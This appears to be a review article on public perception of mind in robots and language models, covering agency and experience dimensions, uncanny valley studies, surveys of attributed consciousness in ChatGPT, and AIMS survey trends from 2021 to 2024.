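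The finer division into body, heart and mind also lets researchers ask whether people consistently rate one dimension above another. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Emotions as the product of body and mind*, reanalysed 1,758 adults' ratings, mostly of robots, beetles and other animals. Across the samples, heart scored higher than body in only 4% to 11% of comparisons, and higher than mind in only 1% to 4%. Neither body nor mind consistently scored higher than the other. Participants gave high heart scores almost only when they had also attributed both body and mind, and when the body score was zero, heart scores did not rise with mind scores.

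This pattern implies that better memory and perception would not persuade people that a robot feels pride or guilt, because it would still lack a body. The researchers suggest that people hold a folk theory that emotions arise from sensation and thought together. A simpler explanation is that guilt and pride are demanding capacities, which people attribute last. Participants in Knobe and Prinz's study also thought an enchanted chair could be happy, which suggests that flesh is not strictly necessary for people to attribute emotion.

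### Factor analyses of a single machine

When many people rate one machine, their ratings come closest to the lower half of the constructed table, because they include no beetle or dog to create correlations. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 American adults rate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on forty capacities. They found an emotional factor (26% of the variance), a cognitive factor (15%) and a physiological factor (5%). Computing now grouped with remembering and reasoning, as expected if its negative loading on body came from mixing beetles with robots. Intentions, beliefs and free will grouped with the emotional capacities. So people who disagree about whether language models have intentions tend to disagree about whether they have feelings too, and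 someone can credit a model fully with reasoning without crediting it with any aims of its own.

On a scale from 1 to 7, language models averaged 1.12 for bodily capacities. Almost everybody agreed that the models had none, which left hardly any disagreement to analyse, so the 5% does not mean that these capacities matter little to people. Chen and colleagues had also dropped pain and nausea from the list. Colombatto and Fleming, by contrast, had found two factors in ratings of ChatGPT.

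Studies of robots have produced similarly mixed results. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* collected ratings of a robot named George on 17 of the capacities from the 2007 study. The first analysis gave three factors, one of which combined morality with understanding emotions. A second analysis was set to extract two factors, which the paper labelled agency and experience. Researchers often have good reasons to fix the number of factors in advance, such as comparability with earlier work, but a study that does so is not evidence for that number. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, two factors did emerge from ratings that people made after playing a game, but morality belonged to experience. An agency score from that study would therefore measure planning, thought and memory but leave out morality, the capacity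 that most obviously connects agency with responsibility.

At the other extreme, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) reports that people who use language models for emotional support did not distinguish between a system's human-likeness, its understanding of their feelings and its sharing of them. All the questions loaded on one factor. They covered how an interaction felt and left out capacities such as hunger and planning, so the result does not count against two dimensions of perceived mind. It may still indicate that people who are asked about a chatbot's empathy answer with a general impression.

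### When two are good enough

Most researchers who study AI still use two dimensions, for practical reasons. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) acknowledges the one-, three- and five-part models, but keeps agency and experience because they have replicated for robots and predict how people respond to them. For example, in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) measured people's beliefs about AI before a 15-minute conversation with a chatbot companion. People who attributed more agency to AI later saw more potential for the companion to inspire and improve them, while those who attributed more experience saw more potential for closeness and care. A single score would have obscured this difference. Banks and Li did not test whether three scores would have revealed more.

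Two dimensions are enough for comparing different kinds of beings, such as a robot with a dog or a company with an infant. They also suit broad studies of whether perceived feeling and perceived thinking have different consequences. They are too coarse to explain why people blame a machine, because blame may depend only on how much moral judgment people think the machine has. They can also mislead in studies that follow one kind of AI system as it improves. If chatbots gain better memory, their agency scores will rise even if nobody thinks they have become better at telling right from wrong.

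Measuring the additional dimensions takes little extra work. Malle's questionnaire has 20 items, two more than the 2007 list, and researchers can score it on three dimensions or five. Those who prefer two can still check whether both parts of agency, moral and reality-interaction, lead to the same conclusion, and then add their items together.

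## How people judge the minds of robots

Kismet, the only robot in the 2007 survey, scored very low on experience and middling on agency. Researchers have since asked about hundreds of robots and found that people generally attribute more agency than experience to them. The amount of agency varies widely from robot to robot, so Kismet's middling score does not represent robots in general.

### From vacuum cleaners to androids

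In the broadest comparison, *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, 300 people judged all 251 robots in the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, a collection of robot images. Overall, they too saw more agency than experience in the robots.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* summarises an earlier survey of eight real products alongside living things. Of the products, the Roomba vacuum cleaner ranked lowest on experience. Beam, a video screen for remote meetings, ranked lowest on agency, perhaps because a person on the other end does the acting. The human-like robots Sophia and Atlas ranked highest on both. All eight scored higher on agency than a human fetus and lower on experience, which fits the usual profile, but they also scored lower on agency than a frog. Kismet's middling score in the 2007 survey was likewise relative to the other characters in it.

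Robots that look more human are generally rated higher on both agency and experience, though researchers disagree about the shape of the relationship. *Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) used images ranging from mechanical through humanoid to human. The results fitted two straight lines, the first flat, so making a very mechanical robot slightly less mechanical did not raise its ratings. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, perceived experience levelled off at medium human-likeness, while perceived agency dipped at around 75%. The dip comes from a fourth-degree curve, which bends easily, so it needs confirming with a different set of robots.

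A single physical feature can also affect how people judge a robot's mind. *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster showed 200 people realistic computer-generated robots with and without eyes. Participants rated the robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience, and the difference was larger for robots that looked like children.

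A robot's purpose also affects how people judge its mind. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people credit social robots with more emotional capacity than economic robots, but no more cognitive capacity. In *Beyond human-likeness* (2024), Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues had 42 people play games in a brain scanner against a person, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and a computer algorithm. Participants attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed was at least as important. The finding about sociability is less secure than the one about human-likeness because it came from an exploratory analysis.

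Most of this evidence comes from pictures, videos and written descriptions, which may exaggerate the effects. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, varied how they introduced a robot and how it behaved. Both changed how much mind people saw in the robot in virtual settings, but neither did in a real-world setting. Linnunsalo told Dolan that still images cannot show how far the effect of eyes extends to robots that move and speak.

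### Why a feeling machine is unsettling

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until they look too human and become unnerving. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that these robots are unnerving because people perceive experience in them. People expect machines to lack feeling, and a robot's expressive eyes suggest that it can feel. Yam et al. (2021) describe this as a mismatch between what people perceive in the robot and what they know about machines.

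Gray and Wegner first showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot. Half saw its face, and half saw it from behind, with only wiring and electrical parts visible. On scales from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. The face also increased perceived experience, from 1.30 to 1.71, but not perceived agency. People who saw more experience in the robot felt more uneasy, and a mediation test suggested that perceived experience accounted for part of the face's effect on unease.

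This evidence is modest. The average was below 2 even for the face, and the experimenters knew which video each person was watching. The mediation test also can't rule out the reverse order, in which an odd face first unsettles people and then makes them wonder about the mind behind it.

The second experiment left out the face. Forty-five people each read that a supercomputer, the "Delta-Cray", was simply more powerful than a normal computer, that it could plan, control itself and act independently, or that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. In the third experiment, 44 people saw a picture of a man, and each read that he was quite normal, that he could not plan or make goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear.

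| Description | Perceived agency | Perceived experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, merely powerful | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Computer that can plan and act | 3.97 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Computer that can feel | 1.83 | 4.53 | 3.27 |
| Man, quite normal | 4.14 | 3.68 | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 2.30 | 4.10 | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 3.50 | 1.70 | 2.88 |

People were unsettled by both a computer with feelings and a man without them, but giving the computer agency or taking it away from the man made almost no difference. So the unease comes from finding experience where people expect none, or finding none where they expect it. Gray and Wegner compare the unfeeling man to the "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that is like a normal person except that it has no conscious experience.

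The comparison between the two computers was somewhat uneven, because the description of feelings increased perceived experience by 3.5 points, while the description of planning increased perceived agency by only 2.1. This difference cannot explain the whole result, since unease rose by 2.05 points for the computer described as feeling and by 0.14 for the one described as planning. For the man, perceived experience and agency changed by nearly equal amounts, but only the loss of feeling affected unease.

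Novelty is harder to rule out. In 2012 people already knew of machines that acted on their own, but a computer that gets hungry would have surprised them. Gray and Wegner accept that familiarity probably explains part of the difference. They also didn't test a computer with both capacities, and only about 15 people read each description.

### Other sources of unease

Later research partly supports the special role of feeling. According to *Mind reading machines*, several studies show that people find machines with experience harder to accept, and often eerier, than machines with agency. But in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) suspect that high agency and high experience together cause aversion, and they describe the evidence even for this broader claim as mixed.

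*More than appearance* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that mental ability in general can put people off robots. In two experiments with 80 people each, participants disliked human-like robots more when the robots had high mental ability, but only when that ability was directed at the robot itself and not at understanding other people. There was no such difference for mechanical-looking robots, which is hard to reconcile with the Delta-Cray, a machine that unsettled people despite having no human features.

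The two results may reflect different reactions. Yin and colleagues asked how likeable the robots were and treated likeability as the opposite of eeriness. But in *Matter Over Mind*, an experiment in Ratajczyk's doctoral thesis, a robotic look made a character eerier but no less likeable. In the experiment, 116 people played a spoken game in virtual reality with a character that looked like a robot or a human. Ratajczyk also told participants that either an AI or a human user controlled the character, and what they were told had no significant effect on eeriness. This is only indirect evidence against the idea that beliefs about minds cause the unease, because nobody was told that the AI had feelings.

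Part of the uncanny valley effect seems to have nothing to do with minds. Diel and MacDorman (*Creepy cats and strange high houses*, 2021) tested predictions from nine types of theory on 136 people, and their results favoured configural processing, meaning sensitivity to how the parts of a familiar thing are arranged. A house with slightly wrong features can be eerie even though people have no expectations about whether a house can feel. Gray and Wegner also mention that monkeys show the effect, and conclude that it has several causes. Perceived experience explains well why people dislike the idea of a computer that suffers, but explains less well why they dislike a particular robot's face.

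### Saying outright that a robot has a mind

Rating a robot's capacities ("mind perception") is different from saying that it has a mind ("mind ascription"). Koban and Banks (2023) draw this distinction in *It feels, therefore it is* and compare the two using data from six earlier studies with 967 participants. All six used the same humanoid robot, "Ray", and a hidden operator selected its responses. Participants saw Ray in action, rated it from 1 to 7 on Malle's 20 capacities, and answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had a mind. "Social-moral" in the table corresponds to Malle's "moral and mental regulation".

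| What Ray did | People | Reality interaction | Social-moral | Affect | "It has a mind" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests, on screen | 125 | 5.53 | 3.81 | 2.68 | 70% |
| Theory-of-mind tests, in person | 74 | 5.50 | 4.07 | 3.73 | 53% |
| Socialising, tasks and play | 106 | 4.80 | 3.73 | 2.55 | 47% |
| Moral and immoral acts | 176 | 4.59 | 4.27 | 3.01 | 38% |
| Morally ambiguous acts, first sample | 76 | 5.10 | 4.49 | 3.36 | 55% |
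| Morally ambiguous acts, second sample | 410 | 4.87 | 4.62 | 3.50 | 56% |

People still attribute more agency than experience to a robot when they watch it do something. Ratings of affect, which is close to experience, averaged below the scale midpoint of 4 in every study, while perceiving, remembering and communicating averaged well above it. The social-moral part of agency fell between the two.

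Of the 967 people, 516 (53%) said that Ray had a mind. Koban and Banks used logistic regression to test which of three ratings were associated with saying yes. Each extra point of perceived affect multiplied the odds of a yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) by 1.76, with the other two ratings held constant. Someone with an even chance of saying yes would therefore have a chance of about 64% if they rated affect one point higher. An extra point for reality interaction multiplied the odds by 1.40, which would raise an even chance to about 58%. Social-moral capacity had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.08).

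Perceived feeling was a significant predictor in five of the six studies, and the exception had only 76 participants. It was a stronger predictor than reality interaction, but the difference may be smaller than it looks because noisier measures tend to show weaker associations. The reality-interaction scale had four questions and was less consistent than the affect scale, which had eight and was highly consistent.

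In the regressions, individuals who see more feeling in Ray are more likely to say it has a mind, but the averages in the table give a different impression. Across the six studies, the average affect score is practically unrelated to the share of yes answers, and the study with the most yes answers had the second-lowest affect score. The share of yes answers follows reality interaction more closely. Six studies with different samples can't establish much, but they suggest that a situation that makes Ray seem to feel more need not persuade more people that it has a mind. The same contrast between individuals and averages separates the results of Weisman and colleagues from those of the 2007 survey.

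The regressions also don't show that perceiving feelings in a robot leads people to attribute a mind to it. Participants answered both sets of questions after seeing the robot. Koban and Banks point out that some may have decided quickly that Ray had a mind and then rated its feelings higher to match.

### Explicit and indirect measures

All these answers are explicit, meaning that people say what they think of a robot when asked. With indirect measures, researchers infer what people think from evidence such as a prediction or a reaction time. In the Sally-Anne test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and somebody moves it while she is away. Anyone who expects her to look in the original place has treated her as holding a false belief. Banks and Li report that for AI with a body, most indirect measures, including predictions of behaviour, do not match whether people explicitly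 ascribe a mind to it. The exception is indirect signs that people see emotion in it, which do match what people say.

One reason for disagreement is that people can usefully predict behaviour from beliefs they think are fictional, as with Dennett's chess player. Datteri (2025) and Thellman et al. (2026) both distinguish attributing a mental state to a robot from believing that the state is real. A person can say that a robot "thinks the ball is in the box", predict correctly what it will do, and still answer no when asked whether it has a mind.

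A more indirect measure is temporal binding, the tendency to underestimate the time between an intentional action and its result. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, participants watched a simple toy robot act and estimated how long the outcome took. They underestimated the interval more if they had earlier played a social game with the robot than if they had dealt with it as a mechanism. The robot looked the same in both cases, so appearance alone could not have produced the difference.

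The implicit association test measures how quickly people pair images or ideas with words, on the assumption that faster pairing reflects a stronger association. Gray and Wegner mention two unpublished follow-ups in which this test and direct questions gave different results. When asked directly, people said agency was more characteristic of the human mind than experience, but in the timed test they associated "human mind" more strongly with words for experience.

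Hietanen and colleagues instead found that fast associations agreed with the earlier ratings. In their second experiment, 100 new participants associated words for both agency and experience more strongly with robots that had eyes. This result calls for some caution because the experience words included "impassive" and "unfeeling", which can describe a blank face as well as a lack of mind. Someone may also quickly associate eyes with emotion while being certain that no robot has emotions.

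Baker, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, point to findings in which people hesitate at first to attribute a mind to a machine and become more willing, rather than less, after further thought. A robot's low rating for feeling may therefore be a first impression or a considered view, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire that people fill in only once.

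## How people judge the minds of language models

Language models can talk about almost anything, but they lack the eyes, faces and limbs that raise people's ratings of robots' minds. In surveys, people tend to credit ChatGPT with memory, knowledge and reasoning but mostly deny that it can feel. Yet one survey found that most Americans see at least some possibility that it is conscious.

### What people grant ChatGPT and what they deny it

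That survey dates from July 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, who published it in 2024, questioned a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States, according to the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for phenomenal consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"), and 67% chose a number above 1. Their ratings of other mental states fell into two groups, one for intelligence and one for experience. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to it.

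In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans the same question in July and August 2024. They also had participants rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, again from 1 to 100.

| What people rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning, reasoning | 59.39 |
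| Phenomenal consciousness (a single question) | 21.51 |
| Experience: admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief, resentment | 12.25 |

The intelligence list includes planning, choosing and deciding, which go well beyond storing and retrieving information. But an average of 59 is only a little above the middle of the scale, so participants were far from treating ChatGPT as the equal of a human thinker. The experience list covers emotions but not bodily states such as hunger, which almost all of Chen and colleagues' participants said language models do not have.

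A principal component analysis of the 20 ratings gave two components that matched the two lists and explained 45% and 19% of the variance. Ratings of consciousness followed ratings of experience much more closely than ratings of intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues found that a statistical model predicting consciousness from experience alone fit only somewhat worse than a model using both, while a model using intelligence alone fit far worse. Participants therefore seem to have understood the question about consciousness largely as a question about feeling. They still rated consciousness nine points higher than the ten emotions, perhaps because the word also suggests awareness.

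The link with use took a different form in 2024, when the researchers asked separately about chatbots such as ChatGPT, digital assistants such as Siri, and "social AI", or companion apps such as Replika. With use of the other two held constant, how often people used chatbots was not significantly related to how conscious they thought ChatGPT was, but how often they used companion apps was. Each step up the eight-step frequency scale for companion apps went with a rating 4.5 points higher, a difference of about 32 points between people who had never used one and people who used one more than once a day. Companion apps may encourage people to see consciousness in other chatbots too, or they may attract people who already see it. Some of the frequent ChatGPT users in the 2023 survey may also have been using companion apps, which would help explain the earlier result.

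### ChatGPT among animals, robots and objects

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues compared AI systems with other things. They had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. Each participant saw a random 13 of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description. For each one, they answered two questions about each of four qualities on a scale from 0 to 100.

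The questions about agency covered how well the entity could plan and work towards goals, and how well it could exercise self-control. The questions about experience covered physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Moral agency combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Moral patiency combined how wrong it would be to harm the entity with how much moral concern it deserved.

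| AI system | Agency | Experience | Moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, general chatbot | middle of the AI systems | similar to a rock | similar to a cat | above a rock, far below an ant |
| Replika, companion chatbot | similar to ChatGPT | slightly above ChatGPT | above a cat, below a chimpanzee | similar to ChatGPT |
| Cicero, player of the board game Diplomacy | 39.42, highest of the AI systems | slightly above a rock | third lowest of the AI systems | slightly below ChatGPT |
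| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | similar to a chicken | similar to ChatGPT | 54.58, highest of the AI systems and similar to a chimpanzee | slightly above ChatGPT |
| Jennie, robot puppy | 21.85, lowest of the AI systems | 16.87, highest of the AI systems | well below the Tesla | 35.92, highest of the AI systems |
| Roomba, robot vacuum cleaner | well below Cicero | 4.86, lowest of the AI systems | 23.20, lowest of the AI systems and similar to a crab | 18.41, lowest of the AI systems and similar to a hard drive |

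"Similar" here means that the difference was not statistically significant. Small studies can miss real differences, but about 490 people rated each entity in this one. If participants had thought ChatGPT much more capable of pain and pleasure than a rock, the difference would very probably have been significant.

For comparison, an adult human averaged 93.72 for agency and 96.93 for experience, while a rock averaged 4.01 for agency and a plate 3.64 for experience. On agency, all 14 AI systems scored above the rock, the plate and a hard drive, but below an ant and a cat. Cicero's agency score was about the same as a toddler's, probably because half of the score measured self-control.

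The choice of questions also helps explain why ChatGPT seems less capable in this study than in the surveys by Colombatto and colleagues. Its agency score was between Jennie's 22 and Cicero's 39, whereas the ten intelligence ratings in those surveys averaged 59. Ladak and colleagues did not ask about memory, knowledge or communication, which a chatbot displays most obviously. Their agency score also averages planning, which people might readily attribute to a chatbot, with self-control, which they might not.

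AgentGPT, a program that breaks an instruction into subtasks and carries them out by itself, scored only slightly above ChatGPT on agency. It was an early AI agent, and participants may have known it only from the description, so its score is weak evidence about how people see the agents they now use at work.

Ratings of experience varied much less than ratings of agency. Even Jennie, the AI system rated highest for experience, scored far below an ant. Participants also thought that a corporation could feel slightly more pain and pleasure than Jennie could. This is surprising because people in the Acme Corp. experiments found it odd to say that a company was in pain, but participants here may have been thinking of the corporation's employees, as Phelan and colleagues suggested. As in early research, people attributed more agency than experience to both AI systems and corporations, but the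 corporation scored higher than every AI system on both.

Participants rated Replika slightly higher in experience than the other chatbots, possibly because its description mentioned "emotional support and empathic interactions". Jennie's description similarly mentioned realistic facial expressions. Ladak and colleagues kept the descriptions alike in length and structure, but participants were unfamiliar with several of the systems and had little other information about them.

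The AI systems scored higher on the moral questions than on the corresponding questions about mind, and their ranking changed. Cicero was rated highest on agency but nearly lowest on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people respond to the harm a system could do. A self-driving car can kill someone, and a bad conversation with Replika or the mental-health chatbot Wysa could seriously hurt a vulnerable user, whereas Cicero plays a board game. Having a body may raise ratings of moral patiency, since two animal-like robots, a humanoid robot and a car scored above every chatbot.

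### Why "most people" and "near the floor" can both be true

One survey found that 67% of people attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, while another found that people thought it was about as capable of feeling as a rock. These results seem to conflict mostly because the first is a count of people who attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, while the second is based on people's average answers. The surveys also asked about different things, the first about consciousness and the second about pain and pleasure.

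In the 2024 survey by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% of the 410 participants gave ChatGPT a score above 1 out of 100, but the average score was 21.51 and the median was 6. On this scale from "clearly does not" to "clearly has", the 57% would include someone who answered 4, which is close to saying no, as well as someone who answered 95.

Three constructed surveys of 100 people, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how far the count and the average can come apart.

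| Constructed survey | Answers | Share above 0 | Average | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 people answer 0, 30 answer 5, 20 answer 30, 10 answer 85 | 60% | 16 | 10% |
| B | 40 people answer 0, 60 answer 5 | 60% | 3 | 0% |
| C | 80 people answer 0, 20 answer 80 | 20% | 16 | 20% |

A newspaper could report both A and B as "60% of people see some consciousness in ChatGPT", although nobody in B gives a rating above 5. A and C have the same average, but in C a minority is convinced and a large majority sees no consciousness at all. The real answers look most like A, with many ratings at the bottom, many just above it and a long tail of higher ones.

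The average rating depends on how many people chose a number above 1, the lowest point on the scale, and how high those numbers were. In the 2024 survey, 43% of participants chose 1 and the overall average was 21.5, so the others must have averaged about 37 (0.43 × 1 + 0.57 × 37 ≈ 21.5). Even the people who allowed for some consciousness were therefore, on average, on the doubtful side of the scale. The 2023 survey had a higher overall average, 25.56, but the same calculation gives about 38 for everyone above 1. The two surveys thus differ mainly in how many people ruled out consciousness, and Colombatto and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the samples.

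Very low ratings may not express a belief. The plate's average of 3.64 for experience in Ladak and colleagues' study means that some participants gave it more than 0 for pain and pleasure. Presumably few of them thought that plates suffer. They may have moved a slider carelessly or been reluctant to use the very end of the scale. Counting every answer above the lowest point as a belief would wrongly include these participants, and some of the 57% may not believe that ChatGPT has feelings either.

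It is also unclear what a middling answer means. A participant who chooses 20 may think that ChatGPT has faint experiences, or that there is a one-in-five chance that it has rich ones. An agnostic might choose 50 without holding a belief either way. When people are asked whether they believe that ChatGPT is sentient, far fewer say yes. Ladak and colleagues note that 10% did in one round of the AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute's survey of US adults.

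The University of Waterloo's headline for the 2023 survey, "Most people say yes", is therefore misleading. So is Colombatto's comment in the university's article that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites the survey to support the claim that conversational AI tends to elicit "high attributions of consciousness". The data support only the weaker conclusion that in 2023 and 2024 most Americans in these samples would not completely rule out consciousness, though many of them came close.

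### Before and after a conversation

Respondents in these surveys judged ChatGPT from memory or from a description. In their 2026 study of companion chatbots, Banks and Li instead had people talk to a chatbot before rating it. They recruited 46 people at places such as community fairs, shopping venues and a museum, and created a character named Jackie in the companion app Replika. Participants first rated AI in general on the capacities from the 2007 survey, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They then read a short description of Jackie, chatted with it for 15 minutes about whatever they liked and rated it on the same capacities. Some asked Jackie whether it had a mind or considered itself alive.

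| When | What people rated | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | AI in general | 4.24 | 2.31 |
| After the conversation | Jackie | 3.92 | 2.29 |

The two rows of the table cover different things, AI in general and Jackie, so they don't show that the conversation lowered perceived agency. "AI in general" might bring to mind a chess program, a self-driving car or the most capable chatbot a participant has used. A participant could rate that highly for planning and memory, then rate Jackie lower, without having changed their mind. To measure the effect of a conversation, researchers would have to ask about the same chatbot before and after it. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, summarised by Ladak and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT twice, and their ratings of both agency and experience rose after they saw its responses to three short prompts.

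Banks and Li's figures for agency also conflict. The average rating was lower after the conversation than before it, but the average change per person was an increase. The second figure covers only 36 people, because the researchers discarded blocks of answers from participants who failed an attention check. Missing answers may explain some of the mismatch, but the results are so unstable that it is better not to claim a change in either direction.

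The averages after the conversation also combine two groups: half of the participants had read that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The sample is also too small to give precise averages, since the margin of error for Jackie's agency is nearly half a point either way. Most participants used language models at least weekly, but only two regularly used an AI companion, so the study is about first encounters with AI companions. People who have confided in a companion for months may see it quite differently.

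As in the larger surveys, people in this study rated agency well above experience both times. On an agreement scale, 4 is neutral and 2 means disagreement, so the typical participant was undecided about whether AI can think and plan, and doubted that it can feel. But opinions varied widely, and at least one person's ratings of Jackie's capacity to feel averaged 5.64.

### Ratings and behaviour

Seeing an AI as able to think also goes with different behaviour from seeing it as able to feel. The 410 participants in the 2024 survey answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice that they believed was ChatGPT's, though it came from an earlier participant, and they could then change their own answer. When the advice contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time.

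Colombatto and colleagues found that people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence more highly took its advice more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience more highly took it slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness had at most a weak negative correlation with taking advice (−.10), yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (.25). Their choices therefore do not support the idea that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people rely on it more, although their stated trust alone would suggest it. The researchers point out that emotions might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health than for questions about population.

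As with robots, what people say when asked about a machine's mental states can differ from how they talk to or about it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users regularly attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge have none, most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they do.

People also disagree about which features of a conversation are signs of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey of reactions to language-model dialogue, in which self-reflection and emotional expression influenced perceived consciousness more than apparent knowledge did. However, the same feature raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'. For example, a chatbot's admission that it might be wrong could strike one reader as self-awareness and another as a scripted response. These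 opposite reactions partly cancel out in an average rating, so a feature that seems to make no difference may still affect many users strongly.

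## How these judgments changed from 2021 onward

The best available series starts in 2021 and shows a modest rise in the mind people perceived in AI by 2023, then an apparent fall by 2024. If people judge minds by what machines can do, perceived mind should have risen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The gap between perceived agency and perceived experience had not narrowed by 2023, though it might have been expected to, since chatbots talk fluently about emotions. Kismet's scores from 2007 can't serve as a baseline because they only rank it against twelve other characters.

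### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute has run the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) describes the first wave. Respondents rate how capable current robots and AIs are of thinking analytically, being rational, experiencing emotions and having feelings, each from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The mind perception index is the average of these four ratings.

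Of the four items in the index, thinking analytically and being rational belong to agency, and emotions and feelings belong to experience. These items cover only a small part of each, with nothing about planning, memory, telling right from wrong, pain or hunger.

| Wave | When | People | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November and December | 1,232 | 942 |
| 2023 | April and May | 1,169 | 1,109 |
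| 2024 | November and December | 1,099 | 1,023 |

Each wave of the survey has new participants. The researchers weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the US population, which makes the averages less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision. The 2021 sample needed the most weighting, which made its effective size almost a quarter smaller than its actual size.

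### Thinking and feeling from 2021 to 2023

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) compared the 2021 and 2023 answers and found that ratings of all four capacities had risen. The average of the two thinking items exceeded the average of the two feeling items by about 23.1 points in 2021 and 23.8 in 2023, so both kinds of rating rose by similar amounts. The 0.7-point increase in the gap is almost certainly sampling error, because with samples of this size it would be statistically significant only if the gap varied very little between respondents, with a standard deviation below about 8 points.

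The Sentience Institute's own report on the second wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023), gives a more cautious picture of the rise. Of 93 comparisons with 2021, nine were significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among significant results. The nine included mind perception, and the researchers single out its item on thinking analytically. The gap would have widened slightly if only that rating had really risen, but would have stayed the same if all four ratings had risen equally.

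Answers to a direct question about sentience changed little. In 2023, 18.8% of respondents said that some existing robots or AIs were sentient, which was not significantly different from 2021. In 2024, 17% said so, and another 38% were not sure. With about 1,100 people in each wave, differences under about 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### The apparent fall in 2024

Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that the mind perception index averaged 45.61 in the nationally representative 2024 sample. That appears to be close to the 2021 level and below the 2023 level. If so, people did not simply attribute more mind to AI as it improved, because the systems available in late 2024 were considerably more capable than those of early 2023.

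The fall is uncertain because the estimated change between two waves has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, judging by the spread of answers in 2024. The figure of 45.61 is also unweighted. The weighted average is probably similar, since the 2024 weights were fairly even, but a careful comparison would weight every wave. Pauketat and colleagues advise interpreting the trends with caution, as they did after the second wave.

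A real fall could have several causes. The 2023 wave took place about five months after ChatGPT's release, when surprise at the new technology may have temporarily raised ratings. People may also have raised their standards, so reasoning that would have impressed them in 2021 no longer did. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

The index also can't show whether the gap between thinking and feeling changed. A score of about 45.5 could come from averages of 57 for thinking and 34 for feeling, which would leave the gap at 23 points, or from averages of 50 and 41, which would reduce it to 9.

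Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Sentience Institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025, but no results seem to have appeared by October 2026. The published AIMS figures therefore cover opinion only up to the end of 2024 and don't include views of systems released since then.

### What respondents mean by "AI"

The 2021 questionnaire asked about "current robots/AIs (i.e., those that exist in 2021)". A question about current AI refers to different machines in each wave. Someone who pictured a robot vacuum cleaner in 2021 may have pictured ChatGPT in 2023. Their rating could rise even if their opinion of each machine had not changed.

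The survey's definition leaves even more room for interpretation. It covers intelligent entities that humans build, with or without a body, and its examples include robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains. A respondent who imagined a brain copy, which nobody has built yet, would presumably give it high ratings for feeling.

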